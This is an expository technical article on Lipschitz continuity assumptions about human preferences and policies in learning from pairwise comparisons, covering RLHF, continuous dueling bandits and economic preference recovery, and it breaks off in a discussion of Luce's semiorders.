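# Lipschitz assumptions on human preferences and policies in learning from pairwise comparisons

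## Preferences over trajectories and what a Lipschitz constant says

Learning from pairwise comparisons is a way to train a robot or a language model when nobody can write down a score for good behaviour. A person compares two examples of the system's behaviour and picks the better one. An algorithm uses many such choices to estimate what people want and adjusts the system to match. The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which was used to train ChatGPT.

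Researchers analyse these methods mathematically to find out how many comparisons a method needs and how good the trained system will be. Some of their proofs assume that a small change in behaviour can shift people's choices only slightly, a property called Lipschitz continuity. Some researchers also require the trained system to be Lipschitz continuous, so that its actions change gradually as its situation changes.

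### What people compare

In the user study of *CRED* (2026), a paper on choosing which comparisons to show people, participants chose the robot trajectory they preferred from each pair. The trajectories appeared as arrows over a picture of a tabletop or navigation task. The researchers inferred what the participants valued from these choices and then ran the result on physical robots.

The procedure is much the same for text. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how language models should use what they remember about a user, participants read a query with two responses side by side and compared them on a five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better". The researchers had answers from two sessions for 75 comparisons, and people preferred the same response both times in only 51 of them (68%). The rate was 73.9% when the first answer was "much better" and 58.6% when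 it was "slightly better". Because answers vary like this, models of preference treat each choice as random and predict its probability.

Both examples fit one format. At each step the system is in some state s and takes an action a. For a robot arm, a state might be the joint angles and the positions of the objects on the table. A trajectory is the whole sequence of states and actions, τ = (s0, a0, s1, a1, ...). People find long trajectories hard to compare reliably, so *PAWS* (Taranovic, Celik and colleagues, 2026) uses short segments of fixed length. A text response is a trajectory with a single step. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) treats the prompt as the state and the whole response as the action.

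The system's policy is the rule by which it chooses an action in each state. A policy can be deterministic, with one action per state, or random, with a probability for each action (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*).

The preference function P(τ ≻ τ') is the probability that a person chooses τ over τ'. It can describe one person answering the same question many times, or a population. *Interactively Optimizing Information Retrieval Systems as a Dueling Bandits Problem* (Yue and Joachims, 2009) applies it to a population of search-engine users, where it is the fraction who prefer one set of results to another. Datasets often capture this probability only roughly. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a dataset of text comparisons, required three to five annotators per sample and then kept the three annotations that agreed most, which hides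 some of the disagreement. By contrast, *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) gathered 31,250 human annotations on just 50 prompts so that others could study how preferences are distributed.

### Utility and the link function

Most analyses assume that choices depend on a number u(τ), the utility of the trajectory τ. Utility is often the sum of the rewards for each step, in which case it is also called the return. But Zhang and Ying (2024), in *Zeroth-Order Policy Gradient for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference*, allow any function of the trajectory with values between 0 and the number of steps. A reward model is a function, usually a neural network, trained on comparisons to predict utility.

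A link function ρ turns a difference in utility into a choice probability:

P(τ ≻ τ') = ρ(u(τ) − u(τ'))

The link function ρ, which some papers call the transfer function, increases with the difference in utility, and ρ(0) = 1/2, so equal utilities give a coin flip. Liu, Kline and Wei (2026), in *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explain its shape by supposing that each option's utility has a fixed part and a random error, and that people pick the option with the larger total. Normally distributed errors then give the probit model. Errors with a Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell curve, give the logistic function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). This link gives the Bradley–Terry model, the usual choice in RLHF, in which an option wins 73% of comparisons if its utility is higher by 1 and 95% if it is higher by 3.

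Assuming that a utility exists goes beyond assuming a preference function P. If people mostly choose A over B, B over C and C over A, P is still well defined, but no utility with an increasing link function can reproduce their choices.

### The Lipschitz condition and its neighbours

To call a change small, we need a metric d, a rule that gives the distance between any two trajectories. The distance is zero only for identical trajectories, it is the same in both directions, and going through a third trajectory is never shorter than going directly. For two robot motions, d could be the largest distance between the robot's hand positions in the two motions at the same moment. Whether the Lipschitz condition holds can depend on the choice of metric.

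Asadi, Misra and Littman (2018), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, give the standard definition. A function f is Lipschitz if there is a finite L such that, for all inputs x and y,

distance between f(x) and f(y) ≤ L · d(x, y)

The smallest such L is the Lipschitz constant. For a function of one variable, it is the steepest slope between any two points on the graph. Its value depends on the units, so a constant of 2 per metre is 0.02 per centimetre. L can therefore be interpreted only when the metric is specified.

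Three related conditions are easy to confuse with this one. Suppose a robot presses a button, and let x be its fingertip's sideways offset from the centre, between −1 and 1 centimetre.

If utility is −|x|, each extra millimetre from the centre lowers it by the same amount, and the Lipschitz constant is 1. If utility is −√|x|, the first fraction of a millimetre lowers it far more than later fractions of the same size. This second utility is continuous because it has no jump (a finite change across an arbitrarily small change in x), but it isn't Lipschitz because its slope grows without bound near the centre. A utility of 1 for pressing the button and 0 for missing it has a jump, so it is neither continuous nor Lipschitz.

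A function is β-smooth if its gradient is Lipschitz with constant β, which limits how fast the slope can change. The utility −|x| is not smooth, because its slope jumps from 1 to −1 at x = 0. The utility −x² is 2-smooth, but it has no Lipschitz constant over an unlimited range of x because it keeps getting steeper. Careful papers state the Lipschitz and smoothness conditions separately. *Regret Analysis for Continuous Dueling Bandit* (2017), on learning from comparisons of points in a continuous space, assumes a cost function that is both L-Lipschitz and β-smooth. Yue and Joachims assume one constant for their link function and another for its derivative.

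The last condition, bi-Lipschitz, adds a lower bound on the rate of change, so that different inputs give measurably different outputs. It matters mostly for the link function. Sharma, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Dueling Bandits over Continuous Action Spaces*, require that for utility differences z1 ≥ z2 between −1 and 1,

λ(z1 − z2) ≤ ρ(z1) − ρ(z2) ≤ Γ(z1 − z2)

with λ above zero. For the logistic link Γ is 1/4 and λ is e/(1 + e)², about 0.20. For the probit link the two numbers are about 0.40 and 0.24, and for a linear link both are 1/2.

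The lower bound lets an algorithm infer utilities from choices. Zhang and Ying ask several people about each pair, estimate the probability that one option is preferred to the other, and apply the inverse of the link to recover the utility difference. They assume that the inverse is Lipschitz. Liu and colleagues assume that both the link and its inverse are Lipschitz, which makes the link bi-Lipschitz.

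Both assumptions apply only over a bounded range. This restriction is necessary because the logistic curve flattens towards 0 and 1, so no positive λ works for all possible utility differences. If differences can reach 10, the condition still holds but is little help, because λ falls to about 0.000045 and the inverse has a Lipschitz constant of about 22,000. At that end of the range, an error of 0.00001 in the estimated probability changes the estimated utility difference by about 0.2.

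A Lipschitz constant can be global, or it can be local and apply only within a neighbourhood of each point. *Enhancing Control Policy Smoothness by Aligning Actions with Predictions from Preceding States* (2026) points out that no single global constant suits every region of the input space, so imposing one on a controller can rule out the best solution.

### The condition for preferences

A preference function takes two trajectories, so the condition has to allow for a change in either. It reads

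|P(τ1 ≻ τ2) − P(τ1' ≻ τ2')| ≤ L[d(τ1, τ1') + d(τ2, τ2')]

If there is a utility with constant Lu and a link with constant Lρ, the condition follows in two steps. Swapping τ1 for τ1' moves the utility difference by at most Lu·d(τ1, τ1'), and swapping τ2 for τ2' moves it by at most Lu·d(τ2, τ2'). The link then converts the total into a change in probability of at most Lρ times as much. So the preference function has constant L = Lρ·Lu in each argument, or less. Yue and Joachims use this product for their search-engine problem, and Asadi and colleagues prove the general rule that constants multiply when one function feeds into another. (The same multiplication can make small differences grow over the steps of a trajectory.)

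Suppose the utility has Lipschitz constant 2 and the link is logistic. The slope of the logistic function is σ(z)(1 − σ(z)), which peaks at 1/4 when z = 0, so the preference function has constant 2 × 1/4 = 1/2. If two trajectories are 0.2 apart, their chances of beating a third differ by at most 1/2 × 0.2 = 0.1. For example, if one beats the third 70% of the time, the other beats it between 60% and 80% of the time.

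This is a worst case, and the actual change in win probability is much smaller when the comparison is far from a tie. A trajectory with a utility lead of 3 over the third trajectory wins 95.3% of comparisons against it. Moving to a trajectory 0.2 away lowers utility by at most 0.4, so the new trajectory has a lead of at least 2.6 and still wins at least 93.1%.

A small Lipschitz constant for P doesn't by itself imply a small one for the utility, because where the link is nearly flat, the probabilities can change slowly even when the utility changes quickly. But if the link is bi-Lipschitz with lower constant λ and P has constant L, the utility has constant at most L/λ.

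### Near-ties

The condition has a consequence that researchers can test without knowing anyone's utility. A trajectory compared with an exact copy of itself should win half the time, P(τ ≻ τ) = 1/2, provided that people have to choose and that the side on which each copy appears is random. Now put τ' in both places on one side of the comparison and change only one of them to τ. The condition becomes

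|P(τ ≻ τ') − 1/2| ≤ L·d(τ, τ')

So if two trajectories are close together, each must be preferred close to half the time. With L = 1/2 and a distance of 0.2, neither can be preferred more than 60% of the time. Yue and Joachims call P − 1/2 the "distinguishability" of two options, so the inequality limits how distinguishable nearby trajectories can be.

One pair can refute a stated Lipschitz constant. If τ and τ' are 0.05 apart and people choose τ 95% of the time, then L is at least 0.45/0.05 = 9. But no finite set of comparisons can refute the claim that some finite L exists, since a larger L would always fit, so the claim has content only once someone specifies a number and a metric.

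Smooth preferences also depend on people being somewhat unpredictable. If a judge always picks the trajectory with the higher utility, however small the difference, the link function is a step from 0 to 1. Two nearby trajectories with even slightly different utilities then give P = 1 or P = 0, so the inequality fails at short distances no matter how slowly the utility varies. Assuming a Lipschitz preference function therefore means making assumptions about both what people value and the noise in their choices.

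Two neighbouring trajectories could tie with each other and still have very different probabilities of being preferred to a third, so passing the near-tie test does not establish the full condition. If preferences come from a utility with a bi-Lipschitz link, the full condition does follow from the test, with a constant larger by the factor Γ/λ.

### What papers call Lipschitz

A paper that assumes "Lipschitz continuity" may mean any of several things. At least five objects carry the label in work on learning from comparisons and on control:

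- Utility in trajectories. Sharma and colleagues assume a utility with constant 1 over a continuous space of actions.
- The link in utility differences, sometimes together with its inverse, as in the papers above.
- The policy in states. He and Nakamura (2026), in *Task-Specified Compliance Bounds for Humanoids via Lipschitz-Constrained Policies*, limit how strongly a humanoid robot's commands respond to small changes in what it senses. They add a penalty during training when the response is too strong, partly to make the robot less stiff on impact.
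- The policy in its parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) proves that the action probabilities move by at most a constant times the change in the parameters. *PARL* (2023) puts a Lipschitz condition on derivatives of the policy's log-probabilities, again in the parameters.
- The training loss in the policy or its parameters. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) derives such a bound for a preference-learning loss, on the condition that the policy gives every response a probability of at least some minimum. The loss contains logarithms, and with a minimum of 0.001 the logarithm alone has a constant of 1,000.

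None of these implies the others in general. Zhang and Ying assume that a policy's average utility is β-smooth in its parameters, while the utility of a trajectory can be any bounded function, even a discontinuous one. The two are compatible because a random policy averages over the jumps. Suppose an action has utility 1 if it is positive and 0 otherwise, and the policy draws its action from a normal distribution with mean θ and variance 1. The average utility is the probability of drawing a positive number, which changes smoothly with θ.

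A policy can likewise change smoothly with its parameters but abruptly from one state to the next. One policy type that Liu and colleagues study has separate parameters for every state. A small change in the parameters changes the action probabilities only a little, but the policy can still behave very differently in neighbouring states.

A Lipschitz utility doesn't guarantee a Lipschitz optimal policy. If the state s and the action a are both numbers between −1 and 1 and the utility is s·a, the best action is 1 when s is positive and −1 when s is negative. The best policy therefore jumps at s = 0 even though the utility is Lipschitz. A proof that relies on the policy changing gradually with the state needs a separate assumption.

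There are four main views on whether to assume Lipschitz preferences. The first is that people's judgements mostly change gradually, so the assumption is a fair approximation. The second is that people judge by thresholds, such as whether a robot pressed a button, so their preferences jump. The third is that the answer depends on how one measures distance, because a change that is tiny under one metric can be large under another. The fourth is that the dispute matters less than it seems, because many proofs about learning from comparisons don't need smooth preferences.

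## The case for assuming that preferences change gradually

A robot arm can make infinitely many motions, but people can only compare a finite number of them. A learner therefore has to predict judgements about motions that nobody has seen. The main argument for assuming Lipschitz preferences is that such predictions have no basis unless people judge similar options similarly.

Suppose a utility u fits a thousand comparisons, none of which includes the option x. If we change only u(x), to any number, the new utility fits the data just as well. We therefore can't infer anything about u(x) from the comparisons unless we assume something that ties it to the utility of other options. For this reason, Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2017) make continuity part of their definition of a preference in *Recovering Preferences from Finite Data*. They write that without it, "no meaningful inferences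 can be made with any finite amount of data".

Continuity rules out a jump in utility at a single point, but it still allows a spike narrow enough to miss every option that people have compared. A Lipschitz constant L limits how steep the spike can be. If L is 1 and a tested option lies 0.05 away from x, then u(x) is within 0.05 of that option's utility. A learner can therefore cover the whole space with a finite number of tested options. For example, if options are points in a unit square and distance is the larger of the two coordinate differences, testing the centres of 100 cells of side 0.1 puts every option within 0.05 of a tested one.

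The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of coordinates. Ten coordinates need 10^10 cells. A motion of a seven-joint arm, recorded at 50 moments, has 350 coordinates and needs 10^350. For trajectories, then, the Lipschitz condition makes learning possible in principle but not in practice. A learner has to assume more, which might be that utility is a weighted sum of a few known features, such as speed and distance from obstacles. A weighted sum is itself Lipschitz in those features, so this is a stronger version of the same assumption.

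### Learning by repeated comparison

Most of the mathematics concerns continuous dueling bandits, where a learner repeatedly picks two points from a continuous space, shows them to someone and observes only which one wins. Researchers measure performance by regret. Each option shown adds to the regret the probability that the best option would beat it, minus 1/2. If total regret grows more slowly than the number of comparisons T, the average regret per comparison falls towards zero.

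Yue and Joachims introduced the problem in 2009 for search engines, where each point is one setting of a ranking formula. Their algorithm compares its current candidate with a point a distance δ away in a random direction. If the new point wins, the candidate moves a short step in that direction. Otherwise it stays where it is.

Besides the Lipschitz conditions on the utility, the link and the link's derivative, the proof requires the utility to be differentiable and strictly concave (dome-shaped, with a single peak) over a bounded convex region, and the link to be symmetric and steepest at a tie. Under these conditions, the total regret after T comparisons is at most of order T^(3/4), so halving the bound on average regret takes sixteen times as many comparisons.

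The Lipschitz constant enters through the choice of δ. For large T, the bound on regret is close to

2Rd√T/δ + 13δLT

where R is the radius of the region, d the number of coordinates and L the Lipschitz constant of the preference function. The first term grows as δ shrinks, because a comparison between two very similar options reveals little about which direction is better. The second term covers the errors that come from stepping δ away from the candidate, each of which costs at most δL per comparison. Making δ proportional to T^(−1/4) balances the two terms and gives T^(3/4). Without a finite L, the second term has no limit.

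The learner doesn't need to know L precisely. Yue and Joachims ran simulations in 50 dimensions and varied their guess at the unknown constants over a fivefold range. With a quadratic utility, average regret stayed between 0.30 and 0.47, compared with about 1 for a random point. Their proof relies on the Lipschitz condition, but the algorithm also did well on real web-search data, where utility is discontinuous because a tiny change in the ranking formula can swap two documents. The final rankings scored between 0.589 and 0.596 out of a possible 1, while a standard supervised method scored 0.612.

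### What convexity adds

A Lipschitz constant limits how much worse a neighbouring option can be, but it doesn't indicate where the best option lies. Concavity of the utility does, as does convexity of a cost, which is the same condition with the sign reversed. When the cost is convex, every downhill path leads to the minimum, so a learner can compare neighbouring options, move toward the winners and ignore the rest of the space. This is why the number of coordinates, d, enters Yue and Joachims's final bound only as √d and not in the exponent of T.

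A convex function is already Lipschitz on any closed, bounded region inside its domain, and can become infinitely steep only at the edge. In these proofs, the Lipschitz assumption mainly supplies a number for the bound, and convexity makes the search possible. The proofs are therefore weaker support for Lipschitz preferences in robotics, where convexity is often implausible. For example, a robot can pass an obstacle on the left or on the right, and both may be fine, but the average of the two motions hits it.

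Stronger conditions on the shape of the cost allow faster learning. Besides the Lipschitz and β-smooth conditions, *Regret Analysis for Continuous Dueling Bandit* requires a cost that is twice differentiable and strongly convex, meaning it curves upwards at least as fast as some quadratic. Regret then falls to order √(T log T), which is within a logarithmic factor of the best possible. Saha, Koren and Mansour (2022), in *Dueling Convex Optimization with General Preferences*, call these conditions "often impractical for modeling any real-world preference feedback". They require only a convex, β-smooth cost and a link that behaves well near ties. They don't list the Lipschitz condition, but their cost still satisfies it, since a β-smooth function on a bounded region has a bounded slope.

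The most important factor in their result is how quickly the link function rises from a tie. If P − 1/2 grows like the p-th power of the utility difference, finding an option within ε of the best takes on the order of ε^(−4p) comparisons, or ε^(−2p) if the cost function is strongly convex. For the logistic link, p is 1, so ten times the precision takes 10,000 times as many comparisons, or 100 times as many with strong convexity. If people barely notice small differences and p is 3, it takes 10^12 times as many without strong convexity. Preferences can therefore change too gradually for a learner, so the lower bound in the bi-Lipschitz condition matters as much as the upper bound.

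*Online Convex Optimization with Dueling Feedback* (Lu, Jadav and colleagues, August 2026) lets the cost change at every comparison, as it might when users' tastes drift. The learner compares two points on opposite sides of its current guess and uses the winner to estimate the slope of the cost. Because the link is curved, this estimate has a systematic error, with a bound proportional to δ times the square of the Lipschitz constant. The constant therefore again determines how far apart the two points can be before the error becomes too large.

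The guarantees compare as follows, leaving out constants.

| Source | Cost or utility | Link | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yue and Joachims | Concave utility, Lipschitz | Lipschitz, with a Lipschitz derivative | Regret in win probability: T^(3/4) |
| *Regret Analysis for Continuous Dueling Bandit* | Strongly convex cost, β-smooth, Lipschitz | Three times differentiable, positive slope | Regret in win probability: √(T log T) |
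| Saha and colleagues | Convex cost, β-smooth | Rises from a tie at least like a p-th power | ε^(−4p) comparisons, or ε^(−2p) with strong convexity |
| Lu and colleagues | Convex costs that may change each time, Lipschitz | Known slope at a tie, not zero | Regret in cost: T^(3/4); about T^(2/3) with strong convexity or β-smoothness; about √T with both |

### Learning without convexity

Sharma and colleagues drop convexity, so the utility can have any number of peaks. This makes their 2026 paper the clearest test of the Lipschitz condition by itself. Options are points with d coordinates between 0 and 1, and the distance between two options is their largest coordinate difference. The utility has Lipschitz constant 1, and the link is bi-Lipschitz with constants λ and Γ.

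The difficulty is that a win rate means little without knowing the opponent. Options in one region might win 60% of comparisons against a poor opponent, while better options elsewhere win 45% against a strong one. The algorithm, ARC-DUELLI, solves this by using the same opponent throughout each round:

1. Fix one reference option for the round.
2. Start with the whole space as a single cube. For a cube with edge r, draw 16·log(T/α)/r² options from it at random, where α sets the acceptable chance of failure, and compare each with the reference. The cube's score is its win rate minus 1/2.
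3. Discard the cube if its score is more than 2r(1 + Γ) below a benchmark, which is the score of the best cube from the previous round against the same reference.
4. Otherwise halve the edges, which gives 2^d smaller cubes, and repeat steps 2 and 3 on each. Every round goes one level deeper than the last.
5. At the deepest level, find the cube with the highest score. Pick the next reference from it, and compare fresh options from that cube with the new reference to set the next benchmark.

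The elimination rule follows from adding up errors. The sample is large enough that, with high probability, the random error in a cube's score is below r. Two options in the same cube are at most r apart, so their chances of beating the reference differ by at most Γr. The score is therefore within r(1 + Γ) of the true value for every option in the cube. The benchmark's error is no larger, so if the score falls below the benchmark by more than 2r(1 + Γ), no option in the cube can be the best one.

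The lower constant λ is needed to show that whatever survives is good. With κ = Γ/λ, the best option beats any option in a surviving cube by at most κ(2κ + 4)(1 + Γ) times the edge of the cube one level up. With the values of Γ and λ given earlier, this multiplier is about 10 for the logistic link:

| Link | Γ | λ | κ(2κ + 4)(1 + Γ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 0.25 | 0.20 | 10.4 |
| Probit | 0.40 | 0.24 | 16.8 |
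| Linear | 0.50 | 0.50 | 9.0 |

These numbers assume that utilities differ by at most 1. If they can differ by up to 6, the last figure rises to about 26,000 under the logistic link, and the guarantee becomes nearly vacuous.

Even in the favourable case, the algorithm needs far more comparisons than people could provide. With a logistic link and utilities at most 1 apart, the worst option still beats the best 27% of the time, so no cube can score much below −0.23. The threshold is 2.5r, so the algorithm can't discard any cubes until their edges shrink to 1/16. In two dimensions, there are 256 cubes of that size. If T is 10^8, each cube needs at least 75,000 comparisons, which comes to about 19 million in total. In three dimensions, the total is about 300 million.

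How fast regret grows depends on how many options are nearly as good as the best. The zooming dimension measures this. It is z if covering all the options that the best one beats by at most ε takes on the order of ε^(−z) balls of radius ε as ε shrinks. In two dimensions, z is 0 for a sharp peak, 1 for a rounded quadratic peak and 2 for a flat plateau.

The regret bound comes from balancing the regret from exploring against the regret afterwards. When the cubes have edge length r, about r^(−z) of them survive. Each needs about 1/r² comparisons, and each comparison adds about r to the regret, so exploring adds about r^(−(z+1)) in total. Once the algorithm stops exploring, it repeats an option that is within about r of the best, which adds at most about rT. Balancing the two gives regret of order T^((z+1)/(z+2)), up to logarithmic factors. Ignoring constants, the regret over a million comparisons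 is 1,000 for a sharp peak, 10,000 for a rounded one and about 32,000 for a plateau.

For the linear link, no algorithm can improve on this rate by more than logarithmic factors. Sharma and colleagues prove this by showing that a learner that receives scores can simulate one that receives comparisons. The learner tries both options, gets a random 0 or 1 for each, and picks the higher one as the winner, flipping a coin if they tie. The first option then wins with probability (1 + u(x) − u(y))/2, as under the linear link. An algorithm that improved on this rate using comparisons could therefore be used to improve on it using scores, which earlier work had ruled out. So under the linear link, the best achievable regret grows with T at about the same rate for comparisons as for numerical scores.

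In the main experiment, the options filled a square, the link was logistic and the algorithm made 10^8 simulated comparisons in each of 50 runs. The first reference was deliberately placed in the opposite corner from the best option. In every run the references moved close to the best option, and regret was well below that of an older algorithm on a uniform grid. Results were similar for five different links and for six other utilities, including a plateau, a circular ridge and a pair of peaks with almost equal heights. The algorithm also worked when the square was ten times wider and utilities differed by up to about 6, so the constants in the proof look very pessimistic. In three and four dimensions, the algorithm used up its comparisons after fewer rounds, while the references were still moving towards the best option. All these utilities are Lipschitz by design, so the experiments provide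 no evidence about whether people's preferences are Lipschitz.

The algorithm takes Γ as an input, and Sharma and colleagues explain, but don't test, what happens if it is wrong. If Γ is too low, the threshold is too strict and the algorithm may discard the cube that holds the best option. If it is much too high, the algorithm keeps poor cubes for longer and regret may rise. The same applies to the utility's Lipschitz constant, L, which makes the threshold 2r(1 + LΓ). With a logistic link and L = 4, the threshold should be 4r, but a user who assumed L = 1 would set it at 2.5r. If the utility jumps, no finite L is high enough. Erring on the high side is safer, but each increase makes the algorithm wait longer before it can discard anything. The user also has to know the zooming dimension to set the number of rounds.

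### Recovering preferences from choices

Economists reached similar conditions by asking whether an experimenter who offers someone more and more pairs of options will eventually learn that person's true preferences. In the simplest version, the person never makes mistakes, so there is no link function.

Chambers and colleagues show that assuming continuity isn't enough to recover a preference from choices. Suppose that Bob always prefers the larger of two numbers between 0 and 1, and that the experimenter never offers exactly 0. A utility that is 1 at the number 0, falls to 0 at 1/k and rises back to 1 at the number 1 fits all of Bob's choices if 1/k is below the smallest number offered. As the experiment grows, k has to grow too, and in the limit the estimate ranks 0, Bob's least favourite number, level with every other number. More generally, whatever the true preference, there is a sequence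 of continuous preferences that fit every choice so far at each stage and yet converge to complete indifference.

The set of possible preferences has to be restricted somehow, but the restriction need not be a Lipschitz constant. When the options are bundles of goods, assuming that more of every good is better, along with a weak form of transitivity, is enough for the estimates to converge to the true preference. These assumptions are an alternative to the Lipschitz condition where everyone agrees on what counts as an improvement, which is seldom the case for robot motions or text responses.

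Even with bundles of goods, transitive preferences that fit the data can converge to an intransitive one. Chambers and colleagues adapt an example by Birgit Grodal, with two goods and a map of indifference curves, each of which joins bundles that the person likes equally. In Grodal's map, many curves meet at the bundle (1/2, 1/2). The person likes that bundle exactly as much as every bundle on those curves, yet strictly prefers bundles on the higher curves to bundles on the lower ones, so indifference is not transitive. A finite experiment that never offers (1/2, 1/2) leaves a small gap around it, where one can redraw the curves so that they don't touch. Each redrawn map is transitive and fits all the data, but as the gap shrinks, the maps converge to Grodal's.

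The problem arises because the indifference curves get close together too fast, and Lipschitz bounds prevent this. Chambers and colleagues require that an extra unit of either good raise utility by at least a and at most b, with a above zero. If two curves are one unit apart somewhere, measured along one good, their utilities differ by at least a. Since each extra unit adds at most b, the curves must be at least a/b apart everywhere, measured by the sum of the differences in both goods, so they can't meet. With these bounds, the limit is always transitive.

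When choices contain no noise, both bounds are necessary. Dividing a utility by 1,000 leaves every choice unchanged but makes its Lipschitz constant 1,000 times smaller, so an upper bound alone rules out nothing. In the models with a link function, the link fixes the scale of utility, so even an upper bound by itself restricts which preferences are possible.

In *Recovering Utility*, Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2023) extend the analysis to people who make mistakes. To fix the scale, they define a bundle's utility as the amount t for which the person is indifferent between the bundle and t units of every good. They assume that all the candidate utilities share one Lipschitz constant and choose the candidate that agrees with the most choices. With n comparisons and d goods, the error shrinks at least as fast as n^(−1/(2d)), provided that the set of candidate preferences isn't too rich.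 Halving this bound takes 16 times as many comparisons with two goods and about a million times as many with ten. The Lipschitz condition can again be replaced, this time by the assumption that multiplying both bundles by the same factor never changes the choice, but the guaranteed rate is then slower.

Their result requires gradual change only in what people value, not in how they choose. They assume that people pick the better option with a probability that exceeds 1/2 by at least a fixed margin, however small the difference in utility, so the preference function jumps wherever two options have equal utility.

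### An axiom about choices

*Lipschitz Bernoulli Utility Functions* (Ok and Weaver, 2021) gives a condition on preferences that is equivalent to having a Lipschitz utility function. This answers the objection that a limit on the slope of utility seems to have no implications for behaviour, because utility can't be observed. The paper studies choices between lotteries, which give various prizes with known probabilities. Classical expected utility theory derives a continuous utility function from axioms about such choices, but doesn't limit how steep that function can be.

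Their new axiom concerns small changes to a pair of lotteries. Suppose that someone strictly prefers lottery p to lottery q. Replace a share s of p with some other lottery p', and the same share of q with q'. The axiom requires that the preference doesn't reverse, or even become a tie, as long as

s < K/(K + W)

where W is the distance between p' and q', and K is a positive number that may depend on p and q but not on p' and q'. The distance is the smallest average amount by which one would have to move the prizes of one lottery to turn it into the other. The closer p' and q' are, the larger the share one can replace.

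Ok and Weaver combine this with the standard axiom that mixing the same third lottery into both options leaves their ranking unchanged. For a person who can rank every pair of lotteries, the two axioms hold exactly when the person maximises the expected value of a Lipschitz utility. For someone who can't compare some pairs, a set of Lipschitz utilities replaces the single one.

One direction, that a Lipschitz utility satisfies the axiom, is easy to check. Suppose p is better than q by g, the utility has Lipschitz constant L, and p' and q' are a distance W apart. After replacing a share s of p with p' and the same share of q with q', the remaining parts give p an advantage of (1 − s)g, and the replaced parts can reduce that advantage by at most sLW. So p remains preferred whenever s is below g/(g + LW), which is the axiom with K = g/L. For example, if g is 1, L is 2 and W is 2, then K is 1/2,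 and replacing any share below 20% does not change the preference.

Ok and Weaver describe the use of the result as "foundational", since in applications one can simply assume a Lipschitz utility. But the result does show what kind of choice would count against that assumption. Take the earlier utility of 1 for pressing a button and 0 for missing it. Let p be a certain hit and q a certain miss. Replace 60% of p with a near miss at the button's edge, and 60% of q with a hit just inside it. The changed p hits the button 40% of the time and the changed q 60%, so the preference reverses. The near miss and the hit can be arbitrarily close together, so no value of K satisfies the axiom.

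## The case that people judge by thresholds

When people judge whether a robot pressed a button, two nearly identical motions can get opposite verdicts, and then no Lipschitz constant fits. The case against Lipschitz preferences is that many judgements work this way. The strength of this objection depends on what causes the jumps in judgement, because random variation in people's choices smooths out some jumps but not others.

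### Four sources of jumps

A tiny change in a robot's motion can change the outcome abruptly. For example, a robot hand reaching past a full cup might leave it upright on one path and tip it over on another path a millimetre away. This jump comes from physics, not from anyone's values. Whether the preference function also jumps depends on what the trajectory records. If the states include the cup's position, the two trajectories diverge once the cup falls, so people can judge them very differently without violating the Lipschitz condition. If the states include only the arm's joint angles, the trajectories are almost identical and the preference function jumps.

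People can value two nearly identical outcomes very differently. If the right answer to a sum is 42, then 43 is wrong, and many people see a similar line between harm and no harm. *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Swamy, Dann and colleagues, 2024) includes a preference of this kind in its tests of an algorithm that learns from win rates instead of a reward model. The simulated judge preferred trajectories with high rewards in the first three-quarters, provided that the return in the last quarter did not cross a threshold. The test shows that researchers take such preferences seriously, although a simulated judge isn't evidence about people.

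Perception also has limits. If two motions differ by less than a person can see, the person has no basis for choosing, so P is 1/2. If the limit were sharp, P would jump as soon as the difference became visible.

Finally, the answer format can create a jump. Most comparisons require people to answer A or B, so someone who finds A very slightly better gives the same answer as someone who finds it far better. If both would give that answer every time, P is 1 for both. A five-point scale keeps some information about how much better they find A, but a learner that uses only the winner discards it.

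### Why noise-free choices must jump

If a judge's answers contain no noise, P(τ ≻ τ') is always 0, 1/2 or 1. Such a preference function can't be continuous unless the judge is indifferent between all trajectories.

The result holds on any connected set of trajectories, meaning a set that can't be split into two non-empty open sets that don't overlap. A set is open if, for each of its members, all sufficiently close trajectories also belong to it. Robot motions form a connected set if, for instance, one can gradually deform any motion into any other.

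To prove the result, fix a trajectory τ' and sort every trajectory τ into one of three groups, according to whether P(τ ≻ τ') is 0, 1/2 or 1. If P is continuous, a small enough change in τ changes P by less than 1/2, so P keeps the same value and τ stays in its group. This makes each group open. Because the set of trajectories is connected, it can't be divided into two or more nonempty open groups, so only one group has members. That group is the one for 1/2, because τ' ties with itself. Every trajectory therefore ties with τ', and since τ' was arbitrary, all trajectories tie with each other.

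The proof assumes nothing about utility and also covers some judges who make mistakes. Suppose P is either exactly 1/2, at least 0.6, or at most 0.4. A small enough change in τ moves P by less than 0.1, so the same argument applies. *Recovering Utility* uses a model of this type, with a fixed margin above 1/2. For P to be continuous, people's choices must become arbitrarily close to coin flips as two options approach a tie.

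The economists' continuity condition is weaker because it applies to the ranking and not to the choice probability P. Someone who always picks the larger of two numbers has a continuous ranking, because if x is larger than y, so is every number close enough to x. But P(x ≻ y) jumps from 0 to 1 as x passes y.

The result doesn't apply to text because the set of possible texts isn't connected. One word can't change gradually into another. If all responses are at least some fixed distance apart, every preference function over them is Lipschitz, and the only question is how large the constant is.

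### Differences too small to notice

Luce's *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination* (1956) objected to the standard assumption that indifference is transitive. Luce's example is a person who prefers coffee with one cube of sugar to coffee with five. In a row of 401 cups, the first has one cube and each later cup has 1% of a cube more than the one before, so the last has five. The person can't taste the difference between neighbouring cups and is indifferent between them, but still prefers the first cup to the last.

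In a semiorder, Luce's model of such preferences, a person prefers x to y only if the utility of x is higher by more than some threshold. Suppose our coffee drinker notices a difference only if it exceeds 0.2 cubes of sugar. The first cup then ties with a cup that has 0.2 cubes more, but always beats the next cup, which has 0.21 cubes more. P rises from 1/2 to 1 across 0.01 cubes, so the Lipschitz constant is at least 0.5/0.01 = 50 per cube. The constant would be higher if the steps between cups were smaller.

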